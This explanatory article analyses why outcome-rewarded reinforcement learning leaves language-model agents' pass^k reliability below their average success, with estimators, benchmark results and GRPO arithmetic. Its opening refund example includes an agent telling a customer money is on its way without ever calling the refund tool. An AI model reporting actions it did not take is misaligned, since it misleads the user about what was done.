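# Why outcome-rewarded reasoning training leaves every-attempt agent reliability low

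## How repeated success is measured and how agents are trained on outcomes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools to look up and change records, and by exchanging messages with a user. The model draws each next word from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same task can differ, and an agent that succeeds on the first may well fail on the second. Every-attempt reliability means success on all of several attempts at the same task. For most agents, it is well below the average success rate. Developers build much of an agent's skill with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for the final result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Researchers disagree about whether this training causes the low reliability. Some blame the reward, the way training narrows a model's behaviour, short practice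 episodes, or rule violations that the reward does not penalise. Sceptics attribute the low reliability to unfinished learning and faulty measurement.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund one item from an order of three. The agent has to find the order, check that the shop's rules allow the refund, get the customer's confirmation, and refund only that item. The shop runs this conversation eight times from the same starting point. The agent refunds the item correctly six times, refunds the whole order once, and once tells the customer that the money is on its way without ever calling the refund tool. Its average success on this task is 75%, but a customer who makes four such requests has a good chance of seeing at least one fail.

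### Counting repeated attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work where retrying is easy and someone can recognise a good result, such as programming, where a programmer can run tests on ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits work like the refund, where the first attempt moves real money and nobody is there to choose the best of ten. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the per-task success rate, then pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Both equal p when k = 1, so average success is the same as pass^1 and pass@1.

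Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run a task n times, count c successes and estimate. The estimator for pass^k, which came in with the benchmark τ-bench in 2024, is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. It gives the fraction of all k-sized subsets of the recorded attempts that contain only successes. The matching estimator for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), one minus the fraction of subsets that contain only failures.

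In the refund task, the agent succeeded in c = 6 of n = 8 attempts. With k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them avoid both failures, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because only two attempts failed and any four must therefore include a success. The same eight conversations give 21% for pass^4, 75% for the success rate on a single attempt, and 100% for pass@4.

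Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula, as in 0.75^4 = 0.32, tends to overestimate pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain why in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Because p^k curves upwards, an observed rate above the true one raises the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. This plug-in estimate in effect draws attempts with replacement, so it can count one successful run as two. The error matters most when k is close to n, the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds on 19 of 20 attempts, the plug-in estimate of pass^20 is 0.36, while the subset estimator gives zero because the only set of twenty includes the failure.

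All of this assumes that attempts are independent and the agent stays fixed. The rate p depends on the model, the software around it, the simulated user, and the program that grades the result. An unpredictable simulated user therefore lowers p, just as an erratic agent does.

### Why the spread across tasks matters

A benchmark's pass^k is the average of p^k over its tasks, which can be very different from the average success raised to the power k. Here are three imaginary agents, each with average success of 0.8.

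| Success rates across tasks | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 | about 1.00 |
| Half the tasks at 1.0, half at 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 | about 1.00 |
| Four fifths at 1.0, one fifth at 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The agent in the bottom row fails the same fifth of the tasks every time, so retries never help. The agent in the top row can solve every task but none reliably. A low pass^k relative to average success therefore indicates tasks with middling success rates, and reveals little about tasks that are too hard. A task with success rate p adds p − p^k to the gap between average success and pass^k, and this contribution is zero when p is 0 or 1. For k = 8, it is largest at p ≈ 0.74, where a single task adds 65 percentage points. The refund task, with six successes in eight attempts, is almost exactly at this maximum.

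*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives a cruder view of the spread by sorting tasks into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved over n runs. When k = n, pass^k is the share of tasks that are consistently solved, and the inconsistently solved tasks account for the entire gap.

High reliability also requires a very high success rate p on each task. At p = 0.95, pass^8 is only 0.66, and raising it to 0.9 requires a p of nearly 0.99.

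Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each to test how precisely it estimated average success across the wider population of tasks. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure, which accounts for only 20 tasks having been sampled, was 0.073. More attempts make the estimate of p on each task more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling few tasks. A difference of a few points between two agents on a small benchmark may therefore be due to chance.

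### τ-bench and its successors

The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024 to test customer-service agents. Each task gives the agent tools to read or change a database, either of customers and orders or of passengers and flights, and a document of domain rules, such as an airline's conditions for refunds. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see and revealing details as the conversation goes on. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. If they differ, the attempt fails, regardless of how well the conversation went. This comparison lets agents reach the right result by different routes, but it misses some rule violations that leave no trace in the database.

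In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on retail was only about 25%. That drop rightly got most of the attention, but pass^8 would have been far lower, about 2%, if every retail task had had a success rate of 0.61. GPT-4o must therefore have solved a fair number of tasks nearly every time.

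These figures are now out of date. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through steps that the agent cannot take itself. Performance dropped significantly when agents moved from working alone to guiding a user. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the older tasks, some of which had listed wrong actions as the expected ones. By then, according to Sierra, text agents that reason before replying scored about 85%. On the new banking tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, the best model scored about 25%.

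More recent results show that models can differ much more in reliability than in average success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks, from hotel bookings to insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success at 66.5%, nine points ahead of Kimi-K3 at 57.4%. The gap was thirty points on pass^20, the share of tasks solved on all twenty attempts, where Claude Opus 5 scored 47.5% and Kimi-K3 17.6%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts but had a pass^20 of only 11%.

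### Training on outcomes

The program that grades a benchmark can also provide the reward for training an agent. In the system that Li and colleagues built, each task has several hidden checks on the final records, and an attempt scores 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. Training uses this score as an outcome reward, meaning a reward given only at the end, for whether the final result is right.

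The usual method for using such scores to improve a model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over its next actions. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for tool-using agents. After training, those agents' every-attempt success was still lower than their average success.

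1. The trainer picks a task and lets the current model attempt it G times from the same start. Each complete attempt is a rollout. For an agent, a rollout contains its reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools return, and its messages to the user. Common group sizes are 8 and 16, though DeepSeek used 64.

2. A program scores each rollout 0 or 1. (DeepSeek's original version used a second, trained model to give the scores.)

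3. The trainer computes an advantage for each rollout, which expresses how much better or worse it did than its group: A = (r − μ) / σ. Here r is the rollout's reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ the standard deviation of the rewards.

4. The trainer adjusts the model so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which the model writes. A limit called clipping restrains how far an update can push a token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

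Then the trainer moves on to other tasks and samples new rollouts from the changed model. In step 4, every token the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent looks up the right order and then refunds too much, the lookup gets the same negative advantage as the refund.

Suppose the refund task comes up in training with a group of eight rollouts, and six again succeed. The mean reward is 0.75. For 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation of a group of G rollouts with c successes is √(c(G − c)) / G, which here is √12 / 8 = 0.43. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43 = +0.58, and each failed one gets −0.75 / 0.43 = −1.73. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the larger push per rollout, up for a success and down for a failure. With seven successes, the single failure would get −2.65.

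Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times a direction that points from the failed rollouts towards the successful ones. The proof covers the first step after sampling and leaves out clipping and the drift penalty. In a group of eight, σ is largest, at 0.5, when four rollouts succeed and four fail. It falls to 0.43 with six successes and 0.33 with seven.

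GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts of the same task. If all eight rollouts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every r − μ is zero and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all eight fail. In both cases the formula would divide zero by zero, so Chen and colleagues, for instance, add a tiny constant to σ, which makes the advantage zero.

The G rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, this probability is 10% at p = 0.75 and 66% at p = 0.95. At p = 0.95, then, about two-thirds of groups provide no training signal on a task the model still fails once in twenty attempts. The first term, p^G, is the probability that all G training rollouts succeed, and it equals the task's pass^G, the probability that all G evaluation attempts succeed.

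Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, as would 17% of groups of 64. These figures come from one fixed model rather than a training run, but in *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report that the number of problems with every answer right kept rising during training. They discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. Adding that step to their other changes raised their model's score from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same step but notes that the discarded problems still use up rollouts. Discarding unanimous groups keeps them from diluting the batch, but the model still learns nothing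 from a group in which every answer was right.

Arguments about what this training does to a model also refer to token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is the average of −log(probability) over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent is about to choose between two tools and gives each a probability of one half, the entropy at that point is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 90% against 10% it is 0.33, and at 99% against 1% it is 0.06. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out that entropy belongs to the distribution at a given position, not to the token produced there, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy point in one sentence and a low-entropy point in the next. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy as the average of token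 entropy over whole responses and many tasks.

A steep fall in this average during training is called entropy collapse. *DAPO* reports it in initial runs with GRPO, where the rollouts within some groups became nearly identical. Such rollouts tend to earn the same score, and a group whose rollouts all earn the same score produces no update.

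## What reinforcement learning has done to every-attempt success

In most published before-and-after comparisons of tool-using agents, outcome-rewarded training raises pass^k along with average success, and sometimes by more. If training made agents less reliable, pass^k would fall or stay flat while the average rose. Pass^k still ends up well below the average, because training leaves many tasks that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others. The open question is why so many of these tasks remain.

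### Customer-service agents before and after training

Chen and colleagues trained two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and the newer, much stronger Qwen3.5-9B, for the three τ²-bench domains. Alibaba had already trained both models to chat, reason and call tools, so "before" means before this extra round of training. The practice set held 563 retail, 271 airline and 1,148 telecom tasks. Each model worked through them in groups of eight rollouts, and each rollout received a reward of 0 or 1 based on the benchmark's success criterion. In the test, each model made four attempts at each of 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks.

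The table compares GRPO with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant that measures how far the model's probabilities have shifted over a whole response instead of token by token. "Mean pass^k" is the average of pass^1 through pass^4. All figures are percentages.

| Model and domain | Average success: before | GRPO | GSPO | Mean pass^k: before | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
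| Qwen3-8B, retail | 45.6 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 31.0 | 46.5 | 39.0 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, telecom | 36.8 | 36.8 | 45.0 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 82.5 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 60.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 47.0 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 92.1 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 |

Mean pass^k rose in all twelve comparisons, though by only 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on telecom. For Qwen3-8B on retail and airline, mean pass^k rose less than average success did. With GRPO on airline, for example, it rose 10.5 points while average success rose 15.5. For Qwen3.5-9B, mean pass^k rose more than average success in every domain and with both methods, but the difference was only between half a point and two and a half points.

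The mean includes pass^1, which is average success, so it slightly obscures these differences. With k = 1 excluded, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's mean on airline from 11.0% to 19.8% (8.8 points), and GSPO raised Qwen3.5-9B's from 42.5% to 64.3% (21.8 points).

The "before" figures for Qwen3-8B on retail are slightly inconsistent. With four attempts per task and the estimators given earlier, the published pass@k and pass^k are possible only if average success was at least 47.7%, but the reported average is 45.6%. If the average is wrong, GRPO's gain on retail was at most 20 points instead of 22, and perhaps much less. The airline results are consistent and point in the same direction, but they are also noisy because there are only 50 tasks, so a single task changes the result by two points.

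Part of the difference between the two models follows from how pass^4 is calculated. For a task with success rate p, pass^4 is p^4, so a small rise in p raises pass^4 by 4p³ times as much, which is a larger rise only when p is above 0.63. If training raises the success rate on a task from 0.30 to 0.45, pass^4 rises from 0.01 to 0.04. The same 15-point gain from 0.75 to 0.90 raises pass^4 from 0.32 to 0.66. When an agent improves evenly across its tasks, the gap between its average success and pass^k will therefore widen if the agent is weak and narrow if it is strong, whatever produced the improvement. Qwen3-8B started from averages of 31% to 46%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 60% to 92%.

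The turning point applies to each task's success rate, so an agent's average is only a rough guide. On telecom, GSPO raised Qwen3-8B's mean pass^k by 9.2 points and its average by 8.1, even though the average started at only 37%. Much of that improvement must have come from tasks the model already solved fairly often.

Whether GRPO appears to have made Qwen3-8B more or less consistent on airline depends on how the gap between average success and mean pass^k is expressed. The gap widened from 15 points to 20, but mean pass^k rose from 52% to 57% of average success. A widening gap in points is therefore weak evidence that the training neglects reliability. Stronger evidence would be an agent trained another way that had the same average success but a clearly higher pass^k.

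GRPO's result on telecom looks different from the others because Qwen3-8B learned almost nothing on either measure. Chen and colleagues found that the model often tried to use the customer's phone tools itself instead of guiding the customer, failed, and tried again. GSPO made progress on the same tasks with the same 0/1 reward, so an outcome reward alone can't explain GRPO's failure.

### Other training runs

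Few training papers give pass^k both before and after reinforcement learning, but some contain close substitutes. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models to serve simulated customers. They first fine-tuned each model on about two thousand example conversations, then applied GRPO with groups of eight and a 0/1 reward for completing the task. On τ²-bench retail, GRPO raised average success from 31% to 50% for the 8B model, from 54% to 66% for the 14B model and from 58% to 67% for the 32B model.

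During training, Zhao and colleagues also tracked the share of tasks on which all eight rollouts succeeded, which is an estimate of pass^8 on the training tasks. This share rose steadily for all three models, while the share on which all eight rollouts failed fell. So GRPO turned occasional successes into regular ones, even though its reward did not include consistency.

However, this was on tasks the models were training on. The training set consisted of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench. Training went through it 25 times, with eight rollouts per task each time, so a model could attempt the same task 200 times. The τ²-bench versions of retail and airline are revisions of those same domains, so telecom is the cleanest test of whether the learning carried over to new tasks. The largest model's average there rose from 19% to 28%, so some of it did. But the model had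 scored 25% before it was fine-tuned on example conversations, so part of the rise only recovered what it had lost.

The effect can also be very small. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) ran 64 steps of GRPO on a Qwen3-8B model already trained on a large set of synthetic conversations. OpenAI's o4-mini simulated the tools and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Average success across τ²-bench retail and airline rose only from 49.3% to 51.0%.

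Simulated customers can also make the training signal noisy, and so make training less efficient, according to Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*. If the simulated customer gives a wrong order number, an agent that did everything right may still get a reward of 0, and the update then makes its correct actions less likely. This noise could limit both average success and pass^k.

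### Always, sometimes and never solved

Sorting tasks by whether an agent solves them on every attempt, on some or on none shows more clearly than an average where the agent improved. The published figures make this possible for one of the agents above, Qwen3-8B on telecom, which had a pass^4 of 10.5% and a pass@4 of 69.3% after GRPO training. It therefore solved 12 of the 114 tasks on all four attempts, 67 on some but not all, and 35 on none. This means it could solve nearly three-fifths of the tasks, but not reliably. Training had achieved almost nothing in this run, so the split mostly describes the model as it was before training.

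Where training works well, the middle group shrinks. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a language model with a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. They tested it on 1,024 new puzzles, with 16 attempts at each, before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning. These included RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO, which discards unanimous groups.

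| Training | Average success | Solved at least once in 16 | Average success on puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.8% | 73.7% | 49% |
| RLOO | 56.6% | 74.0% | 76% |
| DAPO | 66.0% | 76.6% | 86% |

The right-hand column is the first figure divided by the second. RLOO barely changed the share of puzzles the model never solved, which went from 26.3% to 26.0%. Almost all of the improvement came on puzzles the model had already solved occasionally. Xu and Wang's charts of correct answers per puzzle show the same shift, with more puzzles reaching 16 out of 16 as training goes on. DAPO brought more puzzles to 16 out of 16 than RLOO did and also modestly reduced the share never solved.

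In the GRPO run, rewards and calculator use both collapsed after about 30 steps, so Xu and Wang evaluated a version saved before then. It averaged 44.8% and solved 76.7% of the puzzles at least once, matching DAPO's coverage but with much less consistency. They attribute the collapse to GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can be close to zero, and keeping groups that have no useful signal.

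Countdown is a favourable case for this kind of training because the model has no customer to deal with and no records to damage, and answers can be checked with certainty. Still, the result shows that an outcome reward can move many tasks from being solved on some attempts towards being solved on every attempt, so any explanation of low every-attempt success that rules this out is wrong.

Models are also plainly inconsistent before such training. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a larger model's successful plans for household robot tasks. Before doing any reinforcement learning of their own, they gave the fine-tuned model ten attempts at each of 200 task versions (100 tasks, each with a one-armed and a two-armed robot). An attempt counted as a success only if the plan reached the goal without any illegal action, such as putting something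 into a closed basket.

The model solved 61% of these tasks on all ten attempts, 36% on only some attempts and 3% on none. Its average success rate was 85.4%, so pass^10 was already 24 points below the average. On the tasks it solved inconsistently, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time. On a second test set, drawn from a larger collection of household tasks, the split was 76.3%, 22.7% and 1.0%, and the model again succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the inconsistent tasks.

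Reinforcement learning then raised average success from 87.0% to 94.3% on the first set and from 92.3% to 96.2% on the second. (The starting figures come from a single attempt at each task, which is why the first differs a little from 85.4%.) Only 3% of tasks in the first set and 1% in the second had never been solved, too few to account for these gains, so most of the improvement must have come from tasks the model had been solving inconsistently. Unlike a plain outcome reward, the reward used here gave partial credit for reaching some of the goals and took a point off for illegal actions, so it is not clear that a 0/1 reward would have done as well.

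These splits are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning creates the inconsistency. The planning model had a large middle group before its own round of reinforcement learning, which seems to have shrunk that group. But what the training rewards might still explain why some inconsistency remains.

### Reliability across released models

Comparing successive model releases gives a broader but much less controlled view. A newer model differs from its predecessor in size, data and many kinds of training, so a trend across releases can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

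The largest study of this kind, from Princeton University, is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran five times on every task. The researchers used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, having excluded 24 with known errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files.

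Accuracy rose steeply over the two years of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. All the models were still fairly inconsistent in whether they solved a given task. Models that reason before answering, a skill that companies develop largely through reinforcement learning, were generally more reliable than comparable models that don't. But their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

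This is weaker support than it seems for the view that training improves average success and neglects consistency, because "reliability" in the study is not pass^k. Whether the model gets the same result each time accounts for only one-ninth of the overall score. The score also covers how well a model copes with rephrased instructions and broken tools, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how much its sequence of actions and its costs vary between runs.

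That one-ninth is a measure called outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a right-or-wrong result, which is p(1 − p) and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

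An agent's consistency score on a task is also 1 if all five runs fail, even though its pass^5 is zero. If its successor then solves the task in two of five runs, the successor is better, but the consistency score drops from 1 to 0.04. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the score until the agent solves them most of the time. This may partly explain why consistency has lagged behind accuracy, and why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task, but smaller models may instead score well because they fail more tasks on every run.

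Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, may also have skewed the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models don't let users set it, so those ran on their providers' defaults. If those defaults allow more randomness, consistency was harder to achieve for the models that had received the most reinforcement learning.

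An early preprint of the study also had an error in its outcome consistency calculation, which outside readers spotted. Scores from that version are not comparable with later ones.

CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, reports pass^3 directly. In its 2026 baseline results, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 58%, with a pass@1 of 67%. GPT-5.2 had a pass@1 of 68% but a pass^3 of 53%, one percentage point below the older GPT-5. The smaller open model Qwen3-32B had a pass@1 of 47% and a pass^3 of 31%.

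GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning first, scored 46% on pass@1 and 37% on pass^3. GPT-5, which reasons first, scored 65% and 54%. GPT-5 led by 19 points on single attempts and 17 points on three in a row, so nearly all of its advantage carried over to repeated success. The single-attempt figures are somewhat uncertain because the benchmark's explanatory note defines its comparison score as the share of tasks solved in at least one trial. If the pass@1 figures follow that definition, they are higher than true average success, and the real gap between average and repeated success is smaller than it looks.

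Reliability on CAR-bench also depends on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of the ordinary tasks on all three attempts, but only 46% of the tasks where it first had to work out what an ambiguous request meant.

Chen and colleagues also tested four commercial models on τ²-bench and compared the two more recent ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, with Qwen3.5-9B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 91.2% on retail with a mean pass^k of 85.5%, and 80.0% on airline with a mean pass^k of 71.5%. GPT-5.1 averaged 77.2% on retail with a mean pass^k of 62.3%, and 66.5% on airline with a mean pass^k of 53.0%. Qwen3.5-9B with GSPO beat GPT-5.1 on both measures in both domains, after training on tasks of the same kind. On airline, its average was within a point of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and its mean pass^k was 3.5 points lower, a difference too small to mean much on 50 tasks. On telecom, where there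 is little room to differ, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO both averaged 95.6% with a mean pass^k of 93.6%. These comparisons give no sign that a round of standard outcome-rewarded training leaves an agent unusually inconsistent for its level of average success, but they are inconclusive because the commercial models have also had plenty of reinforcement learning.

Newer models still fall well short of every-attempt success over many attempts, as Claude Opus 5 did in the twenty-attempt test of business tasks described earlier. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the banking tasks in 𝜏³-Bench, listed Qwen3.8 Max first at the start of December 2026, with 51.3%, and Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. The leading score has about doubled since March. These average scores set an upper limit on pass^k, because an agent can't solve a larger share of tasks on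 every attempt than it solves on average. Even the leading model can therefore reliably solve at most about half of the banking tasks, and probably fewer.

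## First explanation: the reward pays for average success

An outcome reward counts every success the same, so maximizing its mean over many tasks and attempts maximizes the average success rate. Raising a task's success rate from 20% to 30% adds as much reward as raising it from 90% to 100%. But the first increase adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the task's pass^8, while the second adds 57 points. According to this explanation, many tasks stay at middling success rates because the reward doesn't favor raising them to 100% over improving other tasks.

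### What a small gain is worth

If a task's success rate p rises slightly, its average success rises by the same amount, whatever p was before. Its pass^k rises by k·p^(k−1) times as much, which is the derivative of p^k. For k = 8, this multiplier is 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 5.6 at p = 0.95, so the same small gain raises pass^8 about 89 times as much on the nearly solved task. The multiplier passes 1 at p ≈ 0.74, where the gap between a task's average success and its pass^8 is largest.

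Suppose a trainer can make only one improvement, either from 50% to 60% success on one task or from 90% to 98% on another. The first raises average success more, but it raises pass^8 on its task by only 1.3 points, while the second raises it by 42.

How easily training can raise the success rate also matters. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong action, and a single adjustable number θ sets its probability of choosing the right one, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p moves easily in the middle of its range and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Training on average success changes θ in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.048 at p = 0.95. Training on pass^8 would change it in proportion to 8·p^8·(1 − p), which is 0.016 at p = 0.5 and 0.27 at p = 0.95. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.95, average-success training therefore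 slows to a fifth of its earlier rate, while pass^8 training would become 17 times faster.

Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern on a different scale in *Prompts Live on an Arc*. They use arcsin √p because a measured success rate is about equally noisy everywhere on that scale. On it, the gradients of pass^k and pass@k are mirror images. The pass^k gradient peaks at p = 1 − 1/(2k) and the pass@k gradient at p = 1/(2k), or about 0.94 and 0.06 for k = 8. The gradient of average success peaks between them, at p = 0.5.

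The same arithmetic shows why pass^8 is a poor objective at the start of training. At p = 0.2, the two-action model's update would be about ten thousand times smaller under pass^8 than under average success. Rewarding average success is sensible while most tasks are still hard, so the objection applies only later, once an agent solves many tasks most of the time.

### Groups without a failure

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, so its training signal shrinks as a model becomes reliable. Okonkwo and colleagues point out that the probability that a group of G rollouts is mixed equals pass@G − pass^G. Once the model almost always succeeds at least once in G tries, each further one-point gain in pass^G on the training tasks lowers that probability by about one point.

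With groups of eight, the share of groups without a failure rises from 66% at p = 0.95 to 92% at p = 0.99. The trainer therefore has to sample about three groups on average to get a mixed one at p = 0.95, and about thirteen at p = 0.99. Zhao and colleagues went through their customer-service tasks 25 times, with eight rollouts per task each time. In a run like that, a task at p = 0.99 would provide about two mixed groups over the whole run.

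Much of the sampling yields no update. When Okonkwo and colleagues trained a 7B mathematics model with GRPO for 300 updates, only 47% of its groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with its own adjustable success rate, and the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% as the problems became solved.

This is an obstacle to the last few percentage points, but a reward for pass^k would not remove it. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives an update for any objective defined on a set of attempts. Each attempt's credit is the set's score with it minus the score without it. The paper applies this to pass@k, where, under a right-or-wrong reward, an attempt gets credit only if it is the only success in its set.

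The formula also applies to pass^8 with a group of eight rollouts. If all eight succeed, removing one leaves seven successes, so every difference is zero. If exactly one fails, that rollout gets −1 and the others get 0. If two or more fail, removing any one still leaves a failure, so every difference is again zero. Only groups with exactly one failure would provide a training signal, and they make up 28% of groups at p = 0.95 and 3% at p = 0.5. All-correct groups would still provide no signal.

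Such an update would also be noisy. Tang and colleagues expect their formula to have high variance because it gives most attempts no credit, whereas the variance of the ordinary update shrinks as the group grows. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a larger group in ordinary training only gives a more precise estimate of how to raise average success. Sampling eight rollouts in ordinary training does not train the model to succeed on all eight.

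### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes what it maximizes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular training methods with right-or-wrong rewards do gradient ascent on the average of a function h(p), which increases with p, the probability of a correct answer to a given prompt. The advantage formula determines h.

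Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, weights each rollout by its reward minus the mean, r − p. The expected update then points along the gradient of p, the direction that raises p fastest, so the objective is plain average success, h(p) = p. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a very large group is √(p(1 − p)). Its expected update is therefore the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)), which equals the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) calls this function GRPO's "surrogate reward".

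The table shows how much a small gain in p counts under each objective. The column for groups of eight averages GRPO's update over all possible groups, including those whose attempts all succeed or all fail.

| Success rate p | Average success | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
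| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |

GRPO doesn't strictly maximize average success, which counts against the simple form of the explanation. In very large groups, it gives a nearly solved task more than twice the weight of one the model solves half the time, which is closer to rewarding pass^k. But it gives the same extra weight to tasks the model almost never solves, which contribute nothing to pass^8.

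The extra weight on nearly solved tasks is also much smaller in groups of the usual size. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight delivers only 54% of the large-group update on a task at 5% or 95% success, and that a group would need 69 rollouts to deliver 95% of it. One cause is that small groups cap the penalty for a rare failure. In a very large group at p = 0.99, a failed rollout would get an advantage of −9.9. In a group of eight, the lowest possible advantage is −2.65, which a rollout gets when it is the only failure.

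*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves the matching error for successes, which get too large an advantage in mixed groups on very easy tasks, even after division by the standard deviation. With seven successes out of eight on a task at p = 0.99, each success gets an advantage of +0.38, where the true success rate would give it +0.10. So when a rare failure occurs, too much of the update goes into repeating what worked.

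Discarding unanimous groups, as DAPO does, doesn't change the balance between easy and hard tasks, because Okonkwo and colleagues prove that it only rescales the whole objective. With groups of eight, then, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the weight on a small gain rises from 1.9 to 2.6 under GRPO and from 0.06 to 7.5 under pass^8. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes only a little of this mismatch.

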